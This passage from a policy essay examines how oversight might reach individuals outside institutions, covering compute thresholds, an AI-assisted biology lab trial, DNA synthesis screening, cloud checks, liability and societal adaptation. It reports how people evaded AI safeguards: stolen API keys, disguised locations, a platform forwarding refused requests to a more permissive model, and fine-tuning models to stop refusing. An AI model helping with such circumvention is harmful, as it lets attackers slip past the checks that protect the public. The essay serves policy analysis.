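Pruitt's day of fine-tuning used far less compute than the EU's threshold. Small actors fall below such thresholds because they start with an already trained model, small models keep getting better, and much of what they do with a model involves no training.

Across more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face, Puri found that the model size needed to reach one mid-level score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also calculated the computing power needed to repeat well-known disinformation, scam, voice-cloning and faked-image campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of them would run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for every campaign in the study.

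Legislators cannot fix this by lowering the threshold. Puri made the same calculation for ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and training software that recommends products to shoppers, and found that it used more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A falling threshold would therefore cover shops and medical researchers before it covered scammers. Puri did not show that such small models could do the harmful work well enough, and concedes that developers may have tuned them to the tests.

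People can also make a model more capable without making it bigger. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three ways of doing so:

- **More computing per answer.** A model can work longer on a problem or try it many times. With one such technique, a model with 4 billion parameters performed as well as some much larger reasoning models. This computing happens after training, so a training threshold does not count it.
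- **A better system around the model.** Tools, instructions and teams of cooperating copies can let a model finish work that it would fail alone. Once someone publishes a good design, others can copy it for nothing.
- **Special assets.** Classified data or rare equipment could give a model abilities that its developer never saw in tests. Few small actors have these, so governments are the more likely users.

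All three weaken a rule that relies on testing a model before release, because the tester cannot foresee every system that people will build. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which is covered by such rules and has an interest in regulators looking elsewhere. But they want other measures to complement the existing rules, and Puri, of the research institute RAND, reaches a similar conclusion about small models.

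If Pilz and colleagues are right that the largest spenders usually discover dangerous capabilities first, compute thresholds are still useful for identifying the companies that a regulator should question early. Regulators cannot use them to identify who has the capability a year later.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on biological uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a tool than without it, comes from an experiment in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the separate filters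 that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with its clearest lead in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%. It also got further on average, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA design task, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

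So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Mid-2025 models probably did not give novices a virologist's skills, but the trial cannot rule out that they doubled a novice's small chance of success.

Models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that tests of the company's 2025 models clearly showed they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Anthropic no longer gives that assurance about its current models, and has put stronger restrictions on the most capable ones. This admits uncertainty but does not show that the new models help. Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would give much better evidence.

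Open-weight models can probably already do what the older models could. If the lag in biology is similar to the lag in cybersecurity, which nobody has established, open models reached mid-2025 levels by the middle of 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, but CAISI measured how fully the model answered and did not check whether the answers were correct.

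The trial is also less informative about someone like Pruitt. The novices could not easily tell when a model had recommended the wrong material, whereas a molecular biologist often could. Prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped, but 84% of the participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale. AI might help an expert more, because she can correct its mistakes, or less, because she already knows most of what it would tell her.

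### Misuse on record

Anthropic's report describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The clearest case of a small actor is a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, who used Claude against European political parties, media organizations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, and students' applications, some from minors. The hacktivist also built a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

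The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. The traffic would have looked to Anthropic like the account owners' own. A company can watch a hosted model closely and still not know who is using it.

Anthropic concludes that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That may be right, but the report has no comparison group, and nobody knows what the hacktivist could have done without AI. The person could plan a month of work and direct the building of specialized tools. In another case, Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company, so the case is not good evidence about what novices can do. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common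 such campaigns are.

Except in one case of distillation, the misuse did not involve Anthropic's most capable models. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched one of the Claude Opus models on AISI's narrow tasks. So by the summer, the hacktivist could probably have run much of the campaign on a model that no company could cut off access to.

The five biological cases in the report all involve working scientists, mostly on state-supported projects, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. They were in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so they used intermediaries or disguised their location. Over several weeks, one researcher planned work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters had blocked such requests on its stronger models, and the company judged that its weaker models gave mostly clerical help. Other scientists used a platform that sent a more permissive competitor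 the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but its operator was back within days.

These cases are evidence about institutions more than about lone individuals. The scientists had laboratories, funding and, presumably, local committees. Like He Jiankui, they apparently wanted to avoid particular checks while keeping their institutions' resources. The report contains no example of an untrained person using AI to make a biological weapon, but Anthropic might never have noticed such a person, especially if they used an open model.

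Companies that host models can investigate how their customers use them, but nobody keeps similar records for models that people run themselves. Hosted models will therefore dominate any list of known misuse, even if open ones are just as popular with criminals. Semafor, citing The New York Times, reports that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed AI to plan attacks. Closed models are better and don't require users to have their own hardware to run them, so many people with bad intentions may prefer them while they can get access. If companies block them more effectively, some will probably move to open models.

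In October 2026, people gave the name "Black October" to a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. The wave is ambiguous evidence of harm, because people who disclose a flaw usually want it fixed, and Lambert thought the strain on those responding looked like the system working.

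### What still holds one person back

In biology the main obstacles are physical. Hong and colleagues gave 153 participants equipment, supplies and eight weeks, but only nine finished the core tasks. Someone working at home would have to buy or improvise the equipment and supplies, and suppliers might refuse to sell them. Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, although they faced no danger and no risk of arrest. According to Anthropic, access to materials and manufacturing equipment also remains an important constraint on conventional weapons for now.

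Pruitt already has the laboratory skills that the novices lacked. She would still need the right materials, and a home laboratory gives her fewer ways to notice a failed step or contain an accident. An AI model can suggest what went wrong, but it can't account for details she forgets to include or do the lab work for her.

Hacking has few physical obstacles, since a person needs only a computer, access to a model and a target with weak defences. AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete success on a simulated network that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Unlike well-defended organizations, the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders.

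A lone hacker can search only so many systems and has to sleep, but AI agents have weakened these limits. Anthropic describes operations in which agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. They also made mistakes. One member of a criminal group that automated much of its work exposed the address of a server and passwords for some of the group's own tools.

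## Which forms of oversight can reach people outside institutions?

In medicine and biology, officials have usually reached people outside institutions through something physical, such as a shipment, a clinic or a warehouse. This approach is harder to copy for AI, because a hacker mostly needs a computer and an AI model, while someone who wants to make a pathogen has to buy materials.

### Where biology and AI differ

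The comparison holds well for how people end up outside the rules. The Common Rule does not cover Pruitt's garage because she has no federal grant, and the EU's one-third rule does not cover her altered model because she used too little compute. In both cases legislators had large organizations in mind, and a capable person working alone can legally avoid the rules. The argument from consent also applies to both. Pruitt may take risks with her own body, but if she posts a dangerous file she exposes strangers to a risk they never accepted, much as she would by growing a contagious microbe.

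The comparison is much weaker when it comes to who bears the consequences. Self-experimenters suffer the harm from their own mistakes, and that prospect makes most people careful. Philip Kennedy, for example, woke from his operation unable to speak. Someone who posts an altered model may never learn that a stranger misused it, and loses nothing if that happens.

A clinic also has an address, and staff and customers who can complain, whereas neighbours would not notice a model running on a laptop. Officials on St Kitts could investigate Halford's trial once they heard of it, and a code enforcement officer could walk into the warehouse in Reedley.

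Biological materials cost money and run out, and each purchase involves a seller who might ask questions, whereas a model file costs almost nothing to copy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI has developed like this, though nuclear technology has not. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nuclear controls have been somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, but that they have still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

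To judge whether oversight can reach someone, it is more useful to ask whether they must get something from somebody else, and whether that supplier can see what it is for, than to ask whether they work in biology or AI. The two fields do not divide neatly. RaDVaC's vaccine recipe was a file that strangers could copy as easily as a model, and a contagious microbe copies itself. Meanwhile, the largest open-weight models need hardware that few individuals own.

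Five kinds of oversight might reach people whom institutional review misses. The table compares what each could do about four kinds of activity.

| | Experiments on oneself | Treatment abroad | Private laboratories | Altered AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by suppliers | Little, since most such DNA is harmless | Little | Strong against people who order dangerous DNA | Weak, and only for rented computers |
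| Review that outsiders can ask for | Useful to people who ask | Sellers have little reason to ask | Useful to people who ask | No established body to ask |
| Lawful routes | Useful to some very ill people | Might keep some patients at home | Little | Might satisfy some professionals |
| Liability after harm | Nobody else to sue | Works if the seller has assets within reach | Works if someone can trace the harm | Weak, since the culprit is hard to find |
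| Preparing society | None | None | Limits the damage from an outbreak | The main protection once weights are public |

### Checks on orders for DNA

A chokepoint is a supplier or service that many people must use and that can therefore check or refuse them. In biology, the best example is the companies that make DNA to order from a customer's sequence. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe the step where a digital sequence becomes physical material as the key place to intercept misuse. The danger became widely known in 2006, when journalists bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier.

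A company that screens its orders does roughly the following:

1. It checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible use for the DNA.
2. Software compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If part of the order matches, a member of staff examines it and may ask the customer for more information.
4. The company fills the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities.

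Most large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years, but smaller ones have done so less consistently. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy making screening a condition of federal research funding. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, summarizes the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. They must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years.

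The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, new machines will be allowed to run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorized. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the old system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new system, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening programs.

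A grantee who buys from the wrong supplier can lose federal money immediately and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But Pruitt, working in her garage, has no federal money to lose. Like the Common Rule, the policy depends on federal funding, so it misses the same people. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

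The policy may still reach her indirectly, because a company that sells to both universities and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who criticized secrecy around the horsepox work, hopes companies will do this and thinks it would make synthetic DNA harder to get for skilled people acting alone. But nothing requires a company to screen private orders, and one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

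A person needs only one supplier that does not check, as the horsepox team needed only one journal to publish its paper. If ten suppliers would each stop 90% of dangerous orders, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten would stop a given order is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Reporting therefore matters as well as refusal, because each supplier a person tries could alert the FBI.

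In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want rules and disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers are lax.

Congress could close the gap by requiring every supplier to screen orders. In June 2026 scientists, security experts and former White House officials asked for this in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and both chambers have bipartisan bills. Large American suppliers support such a law, partly because they compete with firms that skip the checks. Their support is unusual and welcome, but Mehta and Hopkins warn that the rules could favour big companies, which can afford compliance more easily.

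The European Commission proposed the broader version in its Biotech Act in December 2025, partly because national screening rules differed or did not exist. The act would require every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, whoever the customer is, or face fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Someone like Pruitt in the EU would face the same checks in her garage as at a university. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the act as a proposal in April, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

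Screening would have changed little in most of the controversial cases. Pruitt's cholesterol construct matches nothing on a list of pathogens, and neither does DNA for disabling a muscle gene. Screening is a defence against the much rarer person who wants a dangerous pathogen, and even there it is incomplete. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the American policy does not apply abroad, leaves existing benchtop machines in use and does not cover other ways of modifying organisms. AI may also make it easier to design harmful sequences that resemble nothing on a list, so the screening programs will need regular testing against such designs. NIST is supposed to do that testing, but its funding is not guaranteed.

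The cost to legitimate users looks modest. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) cites a RAND Europe analysis that estimated the annual benefit of mandatory EU screening at €4.6 billion, compared with €193 million for voluntary measures. It estimated about €6 of avoided losses for each euro spent. The estimate is shaky because nobody can measure how often a rare biological attack would happen without screening, but mandatory screening would still pay for itself if the avoided losses were only a fifth as large.

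Amateurs could pay more than these averages suggest. A supplier can verify a customer most easily through a university or company, which an independent researcher doesn't have. A community laboratory could vouch for its members if suppliers accept its word. The EESC (2026), a committee that advises the EU's institutions, wants to go further and require a licence to receive sensitive products, as governments do for chemicals used to make illegal drugs. A licence could let a careful amateur prove that she is legitimate, but it would shut her out if only institutions could get one.

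Screening DNA orders also offers some protection against altered AI models. Someone who uses one to plan a biological attack may still need DNA from a supplier, and the supplier can screen the order without knowing where the plan came from.

### Checks on rented computers

Cloud computing companies look like a similar chokepoint for AI, since most people cannot afford the hardware to run the largest models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who train large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The proposal would not cover Pruitt, who is American and in any case rents only eight chips for a day.

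A lower trigger would not help much. A DNA company has to read a sequence to make it, but a cloud company does not normally look at what customers do with the machines it rents out, and many customers, such as hospitals, would leave if it did. From outside, training a model on laboratory notes looks much like training it to stop refusing requests.

Suppose a cloud company inspected the work of the 100,000 customers who fine-tune models on its service in a year, and ten of them meant harm. If its detector caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1,000 innocent customers, so more than 99% of the customers it flagged would be harmless. Some would be security testers and novelists whose work resembles misuse, which would make it hard to clear them quickly.

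Identity checks without inspection are cheaper, and they still leave investigators a record after an attack and make it harder to open one account after another. They would catch careless criminals but miss anyone who owns the hardware, rents it in another country or uses someone else's account, as the hacktivist in Anthropic's report did with stolen keys.

### Review that outsiders can ask for

Some people outside institutions want a second opinion but cannot get one. A university's IRB usually serves only its own staff, and the commercial boards that review outside projects charge fees many amateurs can't afford.

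In autumn 2019 researchers interviewed 35 people involved in amateur biomedical science about what oversight they would accept. They recruited the interviewees around two conferences, one popular with people who work in home laboratories and the other with members of community laboratories. The interviewees cared about ethics, and many were offended by the idea that they did not. Almost all wanted oversight to be voluntary, advisory and run by their own communities, and one warned that "people will start setting fires" if anyone used the word "mandatory" in a community laboratory.

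The researchers asked about six models of oversight. Interviewees thought an ordinary IRB would make their work look more legitimate, but found such boards elitist, slow and mostly concerned with protecting institutions. They liked the idea of consulting experts, and of review by other community members, though they worried about who would choose the reviewers and pay for their time. Online review by volunteers seemed likely to attract trolls. Structured self-reflection appealed to many, and 21 participants in one self-experimentation study had tried it and found it a positive experience. Opinions differed on codes of ethics, like the two that amateur groups drafted in 2011, and one interviewee called them "garbage" because nobody would read them.

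The sample was small and mostly American. People who attend conferences with sessions on ethics probably care more about the subject than those who don't, so the interviews probably overstate how willing amateurs are to accept review. Even in this group, one person said they put implants in their own body whether or not it was legal.

Advisory review has no power to stop anyone, so it would not have stopped Halford, who hid his trial from the authorities, or He Jiankui, who apparently used a forged approval. It could help someone like Pruitt, who is careful but has nobody to question her plans. The unilateralist's curse is partly a problem of isolated judgement, and a reviewer who has seen the same idea fail elsewhere can correct her estimate of the experiment's value. The review would take her a few evenings, and she could ignore the advice.

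A few groups have set up their own review or advice services. Citizen Science Belleville registered its own IRB, which publishes detailed decisions, and the amateur network DIYbio.org ran a service for several years that let people ask a biosafety officer questions. Journals could give amateurs who want to publish more reason to seek review by accepting approval from such boards. But a board made up of friends may lack the independence to judge strictly, and it has no obvious way to represent neighbours or future children, who have the most to lose from a bad decision.

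AI has no established equivalent. If Pruitt wanted to know whether her altered model was safe to post, she could ask on a forum, but the people most likely to answer would already share altered models themselves.

### Lawful routes

Some people leave institutional review because it offers them no realistic way forward. A regulator can reduce that motive by creating a lawful route. In 2025, with the FDA's permission, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy that they and their collaborators had designed for his mutation in about six months. No company could have run a conventional trial of a drug made for one child.

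In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance for such cases, which AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) summarizes. The guidance sets out a "plausible mechanism" framework for gene and RNA therapies that treat ultra-rare diseases, which have too few patients for a randomized trial. The sponsor must identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly connected to the disease, and the therapy must act directly on it. The sponsor should also know how untreated patients usually fare, confirm that the therapy hit its target, and show that patients improved. The FDA still expects enough laboratory, clinical and manufacturing data to show that the product is safe and works.

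Hardly anyone in the earlier cases would qualify. Herpes and HIV are common, the FDA does not count ageing as a disease, and Kennedy wanted to implant a device in a healthy brain. The parents of the girl who died in Shanghai might have tried, since she had a rare disorder, but the FDA would probably have wanted to see the full monkey results first.

A 2025 Montana law allows licensed clinics to sell experimental treatments that have passed Phase 1 trials, which are small and look mainly for serious harm. Patients do not have to be dying. The law could attract people who would otherwise fly to Roatán, and it puts the clinics where American patients can sue them and state inspectors can visit. Federal law still prohibits the sale of most unapproved drugs, so the clinics' business depends partly on the FDA choosing not to enforce it.

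Critics object that such laws lower the standard for everyone, including people who would never have gone abroad. Most drugs that pass Phase 1 later prove ineffective or unsafe and never reach the market. A company that can sell at that stage has less reason to pay for a large trial, which might show that its product is useless. Patients who can buy the treatment also have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. If a disease has 1,000 willing patients and 700 buy the treatment from a clinic, a trial that needs 400 cannot fill its places, and nobody finds out whether the treatment works.

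This objection is strong against Montana's law but fairly weak against the FDA's draft. Nobody could run a randomized trial for a disease with ten patients, so the FDA isn't giving up a trial that was possible. The danger is that companies will divide common diseases by mutation into many rare ones to use the easier route. The requirement for a specific abnormality guards against vague claims to slow ageing but may encourage this division, so a lot depends on how strictly the FDA defines "ultra-rare".

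AI developers can offer professionals something similar. A developer could verify security firms and give them a version of its model that refuses fewer requests. With such access, Hugging Face might not have needed a Chinese open-weight model to investigate its break-in. Legitimate users would have to give up some privacy and complete paperwork, and the developer would decide who is legitimate. A dissident who fears that a government will demand her records would still prefer to download an open-weight model.

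### Liability and lost licences

Courts and professional bodies act after harm has occurred, so they do not need to know in advance who is experimenting, which suits a field with many unregistered people. The threat of punishment can also make people careful before anything goes wrong, and it places little burden on those who do no harm.

The threat is weak against someone with little to lose. Suppose that Pruitt's savings are $200,000 and that a careless experiment of hers would do $10 million of damage to other people. If a victim has a 30% chance of suing her successfully, she can expect to pay:

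0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000

That is 0.6% of the damage, so the threat gives her far too little reason to be careful. A university would have much more to lose, which is one reason universities employ people who can refuse to approve experiments.

Governments deal with this problem among drivers by requiring insurance. An insurer that might have to pay the $10 million would have a financial reason to review Pruitt's work carefully. It would ask what she was growing and how she contained it, and could raise the price or refuse to cover her. Community laboratories could buy a policy for all their members. But compulsory insurance would reach only people who admitted to having a laboratory, and insurers would struggle to set a price for altering an AI model because they would have almost no past claims to base it on.

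Identifying the person responsible can take luck. Halford's participants knew who had injected them, and He Jiankui announced the births himself. When a self-experimenter injures only herself, nobody else is responsible, except perhaps a supplier.

Professional sanctions, like employers' rules, do not reach everyone. Halford and Zayner had no medical licence to lose, and people who alter AI models do not need one. But the risk of losing a licence probably deters many doctors from helping people like Pruitt, and some experiments need a doctor, as Kennedy's did and as editing embryos for a pregnancy would.

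Liability also depends on tracing harm to its source. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats attribution, or establishing who was behind an attack, as a form of deterrence. If investigators found a synthetic pathogen, a supplier's eight years of records would help them trace it. It would be much harder to work out which of thousands of altered models had written a phishing message, and harder still to find out who had made that model.

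### Preparing for what will spread

The remaining approach does not try to find or restrain the individual at all. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They want governments to reduce the harm that results from whatever level of spread occurs. Toner makes the most developed case for doing this against misuse:

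1. Matching a given capability gets cheaper every year, as Pilz and colleagues also found.
2. The danger from a terrorist or criminal depends on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. It does not depend on whether he has the best model.
3. Efforts to keep a fixed capability from him must therefore cover more people and machines every year, and become both more intrusive and less effective.
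4. The best closed models show what everyone will be able to do later. The time in between, like Heim and Pilz's "critical period", is an "adaptation buffer" for building defences.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their defences and building the newest AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for disease and developing vaccines that work against many germs. She is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) also suggests using AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to departures from it.

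These measures would help against people the other approaches can't reach, including an attacker abroad running an AI model on his own computer. They also work against natural epidemics and ordinary criminals, so the money would not be wasted if AI helped attackers less than people fear. Taxpayers and the owners of vulnerable systems would pay for them, and Pruitt would only have to accept checks on her DNA orders. They would not protect customers of offshore clinics, whose risk comes from treatments they chose.

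The main objection is that some attacks move faster than any defence, which is Amodei's worry about biology. Even with exceptionally quick development, the United States first authorized a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting access to some capabilities will probably become more necessary as AI systems improve.

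Toner partly agrees. She supports short delays before release because they lengthen the buffer, and she thinks many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether anyone should try to indefinitely prevent a capability from spreading. She also concedes that she would not be optimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years.

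The buffer between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability has been shorter than Toner assumed. She wrote in 2025 that a capability often takes a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip. In 2026, AISI estimated that models people can run on rented machines lagged by four to seven months in cybersecurity. It is also hard to know when a buffer begins. Toner thought AI developers could already foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens, but the laboratory trial in summer 2025 found no significant effect on whether novices completed the core tasks. Early warnings are better than late ones, but governments that respond to several false alarms may be slow to respond to a real threat.

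Governments are slow to act. President Trump ordered a new DNA screening policy in May 2025, with a deadline of 90 days. The White House published it 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027. That is 29 months after the order, about four times the longest lag that AISI estimated. Masks, better ventilation and disease monitoring need less warning because they work against a wide range of airborne germs, so a government can pay for them before it knows which one to expect.
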